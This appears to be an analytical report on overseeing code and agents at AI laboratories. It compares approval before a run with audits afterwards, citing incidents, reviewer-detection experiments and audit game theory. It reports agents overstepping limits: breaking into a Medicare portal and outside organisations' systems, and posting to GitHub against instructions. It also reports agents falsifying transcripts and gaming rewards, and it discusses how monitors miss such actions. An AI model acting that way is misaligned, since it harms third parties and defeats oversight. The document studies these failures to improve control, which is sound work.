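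An auditor would have had a huge amount to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two people to OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, another research organisation. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

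METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. An auditor would have to identify and read the record that the agents could not alter.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from documents released in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. Published accounts do not mention a general block on its internet access, so OpenAI seems to have relied on the agent to take only what websites offered the public.

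OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past runs that the company began after the Hugging Face break-in. The company then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff there began to examine the message almost 36 hours later. The email came 83 days after the break-in.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

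Approval in advance would probably have changed little, since a request to research medical spending looks harmless. An audit soon after the run would not have stopped the agent from reading non-public data either, but Services Australia could have learned of the portal's weakness in June instead of September. Someone else could have exploited it between those months. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records.

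### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, with the first break-in in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. However, the test environment, which belonged to a partner called Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models did not have to break out of it.

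Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It stopped all its cyber tests that day, searched 141,006 runs, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. For almost all of the delay, then, nobody was looking for this problem. Auditing every run soon after it finished could therefore have shortened the delay from months to days.

Auditing only a sample would have been much less reliable. Anthropic said in August that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It did not say how large the sample was. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs involved in the three incidents, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Rep. Casar's office wrote in a letter to the company that nothing in Anthropic's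 response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a critic's judgement, but these probabilities make it plausible.

One of the attacks happened too fast for a later audit to prevent it. A model published a malicious package in a public software registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security system removed it. Anthropic could warn the affected company and help it replace its stolen credentials, but the model had already used them to get further into the company's systems.

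Someone would have had to test the connection to discover that the network was open; reading the code in advance would not have revealed it. Anthropic lists such a test among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or exposed them sooner.

Safeguards can also stay off unnoticed for longer than that. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. This was a failed safeguard rather than a harmful action, but a laboratory that relies on a limited environment also needs to detect such failures.

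### From later checks to monitoring during a run

OpenAI had already begun to change its monitoring before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which staff were trying out internally. During one test, the model found an improvement to a training method. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, its internal chat, but the model got around its restrictions and posted them on the public code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries in a public competition cited it, including one from a model made by Anthropic, a direct competitor.

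OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Its existing controls had checked actions one at a time, so the model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. The company added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user reviews it. In a replay of a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access.

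This protection did not extend to all of OpenAI's research. The company published its account on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It had mainly monitored the written reasoning of coding agents used by staff, rather than that of models in research runs. Similarly, Anthropic had built up monitoring of its internal agents but, by its own account, overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

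OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitors flag worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

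OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident. An alert alone would also not have been enough, since the one on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it.

Anthropic went further for its own cyber tests, adding an automated classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape the test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. This resembles pre-execution approval, except that software checks each action individually. Anthropic also put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments after pausing them for several weeks, and kept some closed until someone could review them manually. It expanded its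 later checks to cover most other internal use of agents.

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. It caught the problem early enough to undo it by discarding three days of training and continuing from an older saved copy. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about its training environments, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

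There is a little evidence that monitoring during a run shortens the delay. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported him as saying that this had allowed the company to tell New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. The Medicare email took 83 days. This is only one case, described by the company itself, and part of the improvement came from a decision to notify victims before all the facts were known.

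### The cases nobody has found

All these delays come from cases that somebody eventually discovered. If a company discovers 40 out of 100 harmful actions, with a median delay of 30 days, that median applies only to those 40. The other 60 have no discovery date and may never get one. The observed delays may therefore understate the true ones.

Recent cases are also biased toward short delays, because a harmful action that began a few months ago cannot yet have gone unnoticed for years. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. In October 2026, that review could not have found a delay much longer than eleven months, and Ding's uploads went unnoticed for longer than that.

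The number of known cases also depends on how hard companies look. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. According to Information Age, OpenAI's review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 processors and cost over $500,000 a day. A laboratory with fewer resources or less interest might report fewer incidents even if it had just as many. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. Even a complete record of discovered incidents would omit any that an insider or an agent had successfully hidden.

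## How often do reviewers notice harmful code?

Real incidents don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many harmful changes reviewers missed. Researchers can measure one by planting a flaw and counting the reviewers who find it. Most such experiments use ordinary software and the kind of flaw that programmers introduce by accident, so the reviewers' task is related to spotting sabotage but probably easier.

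### Experiments with planted flaws

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. If reviewers at the invented laboratory wrongly flagged 1% of its 4,000 daily versions, they would start 40 needless investigations a day.

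Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, cite that experiment as a sign that manual security review is not very effective, and they tried to find out why. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, and did not mention security. Each copy contained one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by failing to check user input. One allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. The other let a user profit by entering a negative number.

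Of the 80 participants whose code allowed SQL injection, 52 noticed it. Only 14 of the other 66 noticed the unchecked number. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 20 found it, but 60 of the 146 participants still did not.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) compared different instructions for reviewers. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of user-registration code that wrote passwords into an error log and protected stored passwords with an outdated method. One group received no special instructions, and another learned at the start that the researchers were interested in security.

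| Vulnerability | Found with no mention of security | Found after a mention of security |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 81%, including the second look |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 21% | 32%, including the second look |
| Passwords in a log (2022) | 3% | 46%, in a separate group |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 21% | 61%, in a separate group |

In a study by Braz and colleagues, reviewers found 12% of vulnerabilities when security wasn't mentioned and 54% when it was, about four and a half times the share. These figures combine both vulnerabilities in the study and all the groups that were told about security. The paper reports that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds rather than probabilities.

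Two of those groups also received a checklist. One list had 22 items and the other had seven, all relevant to the code. Neither group did significantly better than reviewers given only the instruction.

The participants' explanations suggest that many reviewers know more about security than they use. Several said they had been looking at other things, such as structure and readability, though others lacked the knowledge. The only uninstructed participant who noticed the passwords in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Participants were more likely to notice the passwords if they spent longer on the review, and less likely if they had longer interruptions.

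A hint may be too weak to have the same effect as the explicit instruction to look for security problems in *Less is More*. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* describes an experiment that primed 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in one of three roles. The priming made no significant difference to their reviews, and their attention to security was intermittent.

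Reviewers in real projects seem to write little about security. *SeRe* (2026), a paper on security-related code reviews, cites a finding by Di Biase and colleagues that only 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, addressed security. This isn't a detection rate, since most changes may have had no security problem to comment on.

Each experiment by Braz and colleagues covered a single session with volunteers who had never seen the code. Reviewers at an AI laboratory might do better or worse. They would know the project and could question the author, which should help. But they would also hear the same instruction every day and might go years without seeing a harmful change, so the instruction's effect could fade. The 50% detection rate in the earlier calculation therefore looks reasonable for reviewers who are looking for security problems,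 and optimistic for those who are not.

### When the author wants the flaw to pass

A saboteur, unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, chooses flaws to get past a reviewer, so sabotage should be harder to notice than the flaws in these experiments. But a harmful job may have to do something conspicuous, such as opening a network connection that the experiment doesn't need.

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested real reviewers by sending patches (proposed changes) to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Some of the patches were meant to introduce vulnerabilities. According to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they submitted five patches from two accounts under false identities.

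The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted their paper. Corbet (2021), in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*, reported that the four reviewers put it in the top 5% of submissions. They acknowledged that the idea of a malicious contributor was not new, but thought the paper explained why such an attack might be easier than expected.

In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a group of security professionals and academics complained to the conference that the study had apparently used the kernel's developers as human subjects. The developers had not agreed to take part. Lu (2021), in *An open letter to the Linux community*, apologised and called it a mistake not to have consulted them and obtained permission. The study also made a great deal of work for the developers, because the senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked colleagues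 to stop accepting patches from the university and to re-examine all its earlier ones. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper, and IEEE S&P (2021) announced changes to how the conference would handle ethical concerns.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. This is mildly reassuring, but five patches are far too few to establish a detection rate. Even if all five had contained a deliberate flaw and the maintainers had caught every one, reviewers who catch only 55% of such flaws would do the same about one time in 20. Maintainers also reject patches for other reasons, such as poor style or an unnecessary change, so a rejection doesn't prove that anyone noticed the flaw.

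The episode also shows one reason detection is hard to measure accurately. Researchers who ask permission just before a test warn the reviewers, and the experiments by Braz and colleagues suggest that a warning can change the result considerably. A laboratory could instead ask its own reviewers to agree once to occasional tests on unannounced dates, then plant changes that look harmful but can't do any damage. After a few dozen tests, it would have a rough detection rate for its own reviewers and code.

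*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested something closer to AI research code. It asked people to compare clean and deliberately altered versions of files that define AI models, but it had too few participants to give a detection rate. Results for AI reviewers vary widely. In *CyberDual* (2026), they caught 85% to 91% of the exploitable bugs that AI attackers had hidden in routine maintenance. But *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) found that GitHub's tool made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style, on collections of code with hundreds of known vulnerabilities.

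### Approval without scrutiny

Participants in an experiment at least know that someone will study their reviews. In daily work, a reviewer can approve a change without reading it properly, and a cluster can check that a second person approved the code but not how carefully they read it.

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, looked for signs of superficial review in three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They counted changes that only the author had approved, changes that nobody had discussed, and changes approved at more than 200 lines an hour. They compared these counts with the number of defects fixed in each component in the six months after a release. Their statistical models allowed for other likely causes, such as a component's earlier defects and its number of occasional contributors.

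Review coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed, was a weak guide to defects. It had a significant effect in two of the four releases. In one release of Qt, 18% of the fully reviewed components later had defects, compared with 23% of the others, but McIntosh and colleagues found that this difference was not significant.

Participation in the review was linked to defects more consistently. Among fully reviewed components, those with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases that had enough data to test. Self-approval was significantly linked to defects in one release, and hasty review in another. In the most extreme case, the model predicted five extra defects in a component where authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) describes a similar pattern in public projects, where defects in AI-written code lasted longer and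 spread to more files when review was shallow.

A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour covers about 33 lines in the invented laboratory's ten-minute review. That may be enough when a researcher has changed a few lines since the last version. A new script of 160 lines, the length of the code in *Less is More*, would take 48 minutes, so a reviewer who approved it in ten would be reading nearly five times too fast.

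These findings are a good reason to want real discussion in reviews, but they provide little evidence about sabotage. They are correlations, and a component that a team neglects may get both careless reviews and more bugs. The defect count also includes only problems that somebody found and fixed within six months, so it would exclude a saboteur's change that stayed hidden.

A saboteur can also try again after being caught, and needs only one harmful change to get through. Removing 80% of ordinary bugs in review makes software much better. But if reviewers catch 80% of sabotage attempts and treat every catch as an honest mistake, someone who tries three times has a 49% chance of getting at least one change through. Reviewers therefore need to keep a record of each author's suspicious changes, even when each one has an innocent explanation.

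### Does it help to look later?

So far the detection rate has been the same under both rules, though there are reasons to expect a difference. An approver sees only the code, and may feel pressure to approve it because a colleague can't continue until they do. An auditor also has the logs, the network records and the results, but may relax because the job has finished and nothing visibly went wrong.

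The idea that reviewers feel pressure to approve is conjecture here. McIntosh and colleagues counted hasty approvals, which are consistent with such pressure, but reviewers can be hasty for many other reasons, including boredom and their own deadlines. The experiments by Braz and colleagues can't test the idea, because no colleague was waiting for the participants to finish.

The idea that a normal-looking run reassures reviewers is also conjecture, although the OpenAI responders who let a run continue on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, may be an example. A fairly simple experiment could test both ideas. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same code with the same planted harm, and tell one group that the author is waiting and the other that the job ended normally. A third group could also receive the logs, to show how much the logs help.

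The claim that the logs are valuable is the best supported of these, mainly because some harms do not appear in the code, such as those caused by a job that downloads its instructions. But an auditor still has to find the relevant lines in the logs.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with AI models as reviewers. One of their tests used records of 100 real sessions in which an AI agent wrote software and the user later objected to something it had done. The reviewing model saw each record only up to the objection and had to identify the decision the user should have checked and the evidence for it. The researchers compared the original records with versions that a program had sorted into requests, actions and responses.

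All eight models did better at finding evidence with the sorted version. On average, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 56% of sessions, up from 51% with the original record. Seven also described the decision better, though some of the gains were small.

Long records made the task harder. For the three models that Sun and colleagues examined more closely, the share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of the original records to 42% for the longest third. An auditor may therefore miss something in a week of logs that would have been obvious in an hour of them. Sorting helped at every length but did not remove the problem.

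The method was also tested on five research tasks based on real problems in AI-run experiments. In one, some test data had entered the training data, which made a model appear to improve. In another, a connection to an outside service seemed to work, but the records showed only a stored response from earlier. An AI agent disclosed the problem in all five cases with the new review tools and in none without them. These cases show what an auditor could learn from records, but five selected examples are not enough to estimate a detection rate.

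These results don't measure how much having logs helps an auditor, because the models had the logs in both versions of the main test. The study also didn't test human reviewers, or agents that were trying to hide something. Its results do support organising the logs before a person reads them. Another of its tests shows that a clean result can be misleading. The researchers made 500 changes to software that altered its documented behaviour, and the existing automated tests still passed every time.

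### One hundred harmful changes

Suppose reviewers detect 30% of harmful changes, roughly midway between the 12% and 54% in *Less is More*, and 100 harmful changes reach them. Under pre-execution approval, they stop 30 and approve the other 70, which then run. Under post-hoc review, all 100 run and the auditors recognise 30 afterwards, so 70 go unnoticed in both cases.

The approvers prevent the harm in all 30 cases they recognise, and the auditors only in those they recognise in time. Auditors could make up for the delay by recognising more of the changes, and how many more depends on the harm:

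- If 90% of discoveries come in time, as with weights behind a working egress limit, auditors must recognise 33 of the 100 changes to prevent as much harm as the approvers. Good logs might well achieve that.
- If only 30% come in time, as with false results that colleagues use freely, auditors must recognise all 100.
- If none come in time, as with a leaked research method, no detection rate is high enough.

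An obvious way to raise a low detection rate is to add a second reviewer. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, the second would catch 30% of the 70 changes the first missed, or 21 more, bringing the total to 51 out of 100.

In practice, two reviewers would probably catch fewer than the 51 of 100 changes expected if their mistakes were independent, because some changes are hard for everyone to notice. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of obvious harmful changes and 10% of subtle ones, and the 100 changes consist of 25 obvious and 75 subtle ones. One reviewer still catches 30 on average. But most of the changes that reviewer misses are subtle, so a second reviewer adds only about nine, for a total of 39. A third would bring the total to about 45, compared with 66 if their mistakes were independent. The 90% and 10% are invented, but the gap between 65% for SQL injection and 21% for the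 unchecked number shows that detection can depend heavily on the flaw.

A saboteur who knows the reviewers can make this worse by submitting only subtle changes. Two reviewers would then catch 19% of them.

A second reviewer may also make the first less careful, and if each assumes the other has checked the difficult part, it goes unchecked. One participant in *Less is More* explained a miss by saying, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Participants worked alone, so the experiment did not test this effect directly.

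Studies of real projects disagree on whether having more reviewers reduces vulnerabilities. *SeRe* cites Thompson and Wagner's study of 3,126 open-source projects, which found that more thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities but that the number of reviewers had little impact. Braz and colleagues cite other studies that found a benefit from more reviewers, and one of Chromium that contradicted them. All of these results could be misleading, since a team may assign extra reviewers to code it already considers risky.

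A second reviewer should add more if they are likely to make different mistakes from the first. The laboratory could choose someone with different expertise, hide the first reviewer's verdict from them, or have one person read the code before the run and another examine the logs afterwards. The person examining the logs may notice unusual network traffic from a change that looked routine in the code, but may miss a leak that blends into normal traffic and would be obvious to someone reading the code.

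## Does the prospect of an audit deter insiders?

A reviewer who misses most harmful changes may still deter some, because an insider can't know in advance which ones the reviewer will miss. Deterrence is especially important for post-hoc review, because an audit can't bring back a stolen file, but an insider who expects to be audited may decide not to steal it.

### When does a harmful act stop paying?

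Suppose an insider who attempts a harmful act gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *L* if the laboratory catches them, which happens with probability *p*. An insider who stays honest gains and loses nothing. *G* might be a payment from a rival company, and *L* might be the insider's salary, reputation and perhaps several years of freedom.

If a reviewer stops the code before it runs, the insider suffers the loss *L* without the gain *G*. If the probability of being caught is *p*, the expected value of the attempt is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative once *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). If an auditor finds a completed theft, the insider has already had the gain. The expected value is then *G* − *pL*, which is negative only once *p* exceeds *G*/*L*.

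Some audits happen early enough to remove the insider's gain, for example by finding a false result before anyone uses it. If *t* is again the chance that a discovery comes in time, the threshold becomes *G*/(*L* + *tG*).

The table sets *G* at 1 and compares an insider who would lose a lot if punished (*L* = 4) with one who would lose little (*L* = 0.5). These values are invented for illustration.

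| When the discovery comes | Threshold for *p* if *L* = 4 | Threshold for *p* if *L* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 20% | 67% |
| After the run, in time in 90% of cases | 20% | 71% |
| After the run, in time in 30% of cases | 23% | 125% |
| After the run, always too late | 25% | 200% |

A threshold above 100% is impossible to reach, so even certain discovery would leave the act profitable.

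The chance *p* is the product of the chances that the laboratory audits the run, that the auditor recognises the harm, and that someone identifies the person responsible. If the laboratory audits every run, auditors recognise 30% of harmful code, and investigators identify the culprit 90% of the time, *p* is 27%. That is just enough to deter the insider with a lot to lose, even from a theft that no audit could reverse. If the laboratory audits only half of the runs, *p* falls to 13.5%, which is too low under either rule.

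For this insider, the detection rate matters more than the timing of the review. Uninstructed reviewers in *Less is More* had a detection rate of 12%, which would make *p* about 11%, too low for either rule to deter the insider. At the instructed reviewers' rate of 54%, *p* would be about 49%, and both rules would deter. Moving the review from after the run to before it lowers the threshold for deterrence by only five percentage points.

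The 90% figure for identification may be too high, because experimental code is full of honest mistakes and a culprit can claim to have made one. If the laboratory could prove intent in only half of the cases, *p* would fall to 13.5% even with every run audited. A reviewer can block code without proving anything about its author, so requiring approval in advance has some effect even on people the laboratory can't punish. A 30% chance of rejection reduces their expected gain by 30%. But if a rejection has no consequences for them, they can try again.

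In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) use the same formula, *G* − *pL*, for people who claim a benefit they may not qualify for. They assume that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so an audit that is certain to happen always deters. One of their examples easily meets this assumption, because China fines companies five to ten times their turnover from an unlicensed export. A 10% to 20% chance of paying that fine should be enough to deter them. The assumption does not hold for an insider with *L* = 0.5.

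### Why audits should be unpredictable

If a laboratory audits every run, staff can't avoid an audit by predicting which runs it will check. If it audits a fixed half, such as everything submitted in the morning, a saboteur can submit in the afternoon, when *p* is zero.

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they began to analyse how to verify arms control agreements. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the resulting models, in which an inspector who cannot check everything has to use a limited number of inspections strategically. The inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it.

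In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) calculates how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer period. Suppose there is one inspection in three days, and an employee who is caught loses as much as a successful offence would have gained. The inspector should choose the first day with 25% probability, the second with 25% and the third with 50%. The last day needs more weight because an employee who sees the inspection on the first day knows that the other two are safe.

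In the version where the inspector publicly commits to such a plan, the employee obeys the rules as long as an inspection remains. Once the inspections run out, the employee commits every planned offence that there is still time for. A laboratory would create this weakness if it gave its auditors a monthly quota and staff could count how many audits were left. It could avoid the problem by giving every run the same chance of an audit, however many the auditors have already done.

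A laboratory also has an advantage over von Stengel's inspector, who can discover an offence only by inspecting while it happens. If the laboratory keeps copies of the code it runs, auditors can choose any past run, so code that escaped one audit can still be audited months later.

The better a laboratory's auditors are at detection, the fewer runs it has to audit. With a 30% detection rate, it would have to audit at least 93% of runs to deter the insider with *L* = 4 from an irreversible theft. With a 54% detection rate, auditing a random 51% of runs would be enough.

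*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds punishment to the inspector's choices. Its example is a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital decides how likely it is to audit each record and how severely to punish, and the employee then picks the record that offers the greatest benefit. Blocki and colleagues assume the employee knows the audit plan, because they think an audit system, like a good cipher, should work even when everybody knows how it operates.

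In this model, sampling every job at the same rate wastes effort. With *L* = 4, deterring an insider from using a job to steal something worth 1 requires a *p* of 25%, and deterring a theft worth 2 requires 50%. Auditors should therefore concentrate on jobs with more valuable access, but still sample some of the others, since an insider would otherwise move to those.

Severe punishment also harms the employer in these models. Blocki and colleagues mention that high fines can create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), which allows for several inspectors, notes that an employer who fires or suspends someone has to find a replacement. A laboratory might hesitate to dismiss a researcher it considers irreplaceable, and if she knows this, the threat of dismissal does little to deter her.

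*Audit Games* assumes a rational employee who commits the violations that benefit them. The 2009 chapter *Inspector Leadership* asks how relevant the simpler inspection models are to real conflicts. One of its concerns is false alarms, which both sides want to avoid. If auditors often accuse honest researchers, staying honest becomes less attractive and the audit deters less. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) allows for false alarms and missed violations, and its model is the closest of these to an audit with a deadline because the inspector must discover the violation within a critical time.

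The closest match to post-hoc review as a whole is a scheme from business research. *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) proposes letting employees open restricted information without waiting for approval, then auditing what they did and penalising abuse. The paper's model suggests this can give employees the access they need while controlling misuse.

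According to Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash*, a 2008 study of an investment bank found that 50% to 90% of employees had more access to data than they should. Strict controls can therefore be weak in practice, because managers relax or ignore them to let people work. But Zhao and Johnson warn against using their scheme for a firm's most sensitive information. That fits the thresholds above, since a theft that no audit can reverse is the hardest to deter. Their case is theoretical, and they did not measure whether real employees behave as the model predicts.

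### Audits of village roads

The best field evidence comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), which reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A typical village received about $8,800 for infrastructure. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of projects. Before construction began, Olken told randomly chosen villages that auditors would certainly come.

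To measure theft, he sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much material the builders had used. His team also surveyed local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid them. On average, about 24% of the money villages reported spending was missing.

Raising the share of villages audited from 4% to 100%, which made an audit certain, reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or a little under a third. Almost 20% of spending was still missing in the audited villages.

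Olken suggests that some theft remained partly because the auditors mostly found faulty procedures, which would not have proved a crime. Prosecutions were also rare, and the main threat was embarrassment, because auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. The laboratory's equivalent would be a full audit with a low detection rate and a modest *L*.

Officials also seem to have switched methods. In villages expecting an audit, more of the project's jobs went to relatives of the people running it. An insider at a laboratory might respond to code audits by copying documents or photographing a screen instead.

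Olken also tried to get ordinary villagers to monitor the projects. Invitations raised attendance at meetings about spending by about 40%, but on average had little effect on the amount of money missing. Villagers watched wages, which some of them were due to receive, but left it to others to check the materials. A laboratory that lets every employee read the logs would probably have the same problem, so it should still assign a particular person to do the auditing.

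The experiment is good evidence that people steal less when they expect an audit, even if the punishment is mild. The effect might be stronger among software staff, who have far more to lose than a villager earning about $17 a month from a road project. However, a village official can respond to an audit by stealing slightly less gravel, whereas stealing a model's weights is closer to all or nothing. An average reduction in missing spending therefore does not show how many people would abandon such a theft. A program can also be harder to audit than a road, because it can delete its traces, while engineers can still dig up the road.

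### Certainty and severity

In the formula, a heavier punishment can make up for fewer audits. If the laboratory raised *L* from 4 to 8, the threshold for an irreversible theft would fall to 12.5%. The 13.5% chance from auditing half the runs would then be enough to deter the theft.

Research on crime suggests that this exchange works badly in practice. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarises a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin and calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin reached the same conclusion in a later chapter, *Deterrence*. It reviews research since the 1960s, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*. One explanation he gives is that people also fear informal consequences, such as other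 people's disapproval, which an arrest can bring whatever the sentence.

Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters for deterrence. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks it second, after certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin considers its effect unclear even in theory, except for fines. Anyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person may reasonably want to get another kind of punishment over with. Whether or not speed deters insiders, a laboratory has reason to shorten its audit deadline, because an earlier audit limits the damage an insider can do.

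People can respond only to the risk they believe they face. Tyler reports that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, influence how much they break rules. A laboratory that tests its reviewers with planted changes must therefore decide whether to publish the results. If reviewers catch 54% of the changes, publishing the result could discourage insiders. If they catch 12%, insiders would learn from the published result that they will probably succeed, while hiding it would make the deterrent depend on a secret that many employees might learn.

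Most of this research concerns ordinary crime and may not apply to a researcher who plans a theft for months. Such a person might weigh the risk more carefully than a burglar, or might overestimate their ability to deceive reviewers. Informal sanctions are probably severe in AI research, a small field where people tend to hear about each other's misconduct.

Mild but reliable penalties may therefore deter insiders better than rare dismissals, at least for minor violations. Schneier mentions in *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* that Intel issued "speeding tickets" to employees who broke its access rules. A laboratory could likewise bar a violator from running unreviewed code for a week.

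### Who would care about an audit?

The evidence so far is mostly about people who acted for their own benefit and could be punished by an authority. Opportunists at a laboratory are similar. Suppose an employee is considering mining cryptocurrency on a job whose quota limits the theft to about $1,300 of computing time. If dismissal would cost the employee $100,000 (an invented figure), the threshold is 1.3%. With the 30% detection rate and 90% identification rate from above, auditing a random 5% of runs would be just enough to reach it.

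Aggrieved employees are harder to deter, though this is an inference, not a finding from the experiments. Their gain may be the damage itself, which the laboratory can't take back by confiscating money. They may also have little left to lose. Someone who learns that the company will dismiss them could go from *L* = 4 to *L* = 0.5 in an afternoon. An audit that had deterred them all year would then stop working, and even approval in advance would deter them only with at least a 67% chance of catching them. A laboratory can require approval for all code from people who are leaving, but it won't know about every grievance.

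An audit is less likely to deter insiders working for a foreign state, because the state can offer them far more than an ordinary buyer can and help them leave the country. The 72-hour audit deadline gives them time to leave, so the laboratory might identify the culprit with complete certainty and still be unable to punish them.

A state may also threaten an employee or their family. The same punishment for stealing then deters the employee less, because refusing to steal also brings harm. If the employee counts that harm as a loss of 3, with *G* = 1 and *L* = 4 as before, the threshold rises from 25% to 100% for an irreversible theft and from 20% to 80% under approval in advance.

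The state may have spent years placing the agent, so it might avoid risking the agent for a minor secret. It has much less reason to hold back if it placed the agent to steal the weights, since it may not need the agent afterwards.

If someone uses a stolen account, an investigation leads first to the account's owner, who did nothing wrong. The audit may encourage staff to protect their passwords, but the thief risks little more than losing access.

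Audits can still limit a thief they do not deter. Von Stengel's model includes a case in which discovery ends the offences but brings no further penalty. If an inspector checks five out of ten periods at random, a thief who steals in every period succeeds 0.83 times on average before the inspector catches them. With one inspection in ten periods, the average is 4.5. The model assumes that an inspection catches any theft immediately, whereas an audit may come days later. Ending a series of thefts helps against someone who takes research methods one at a time, but not against someone who needs to steal only once.

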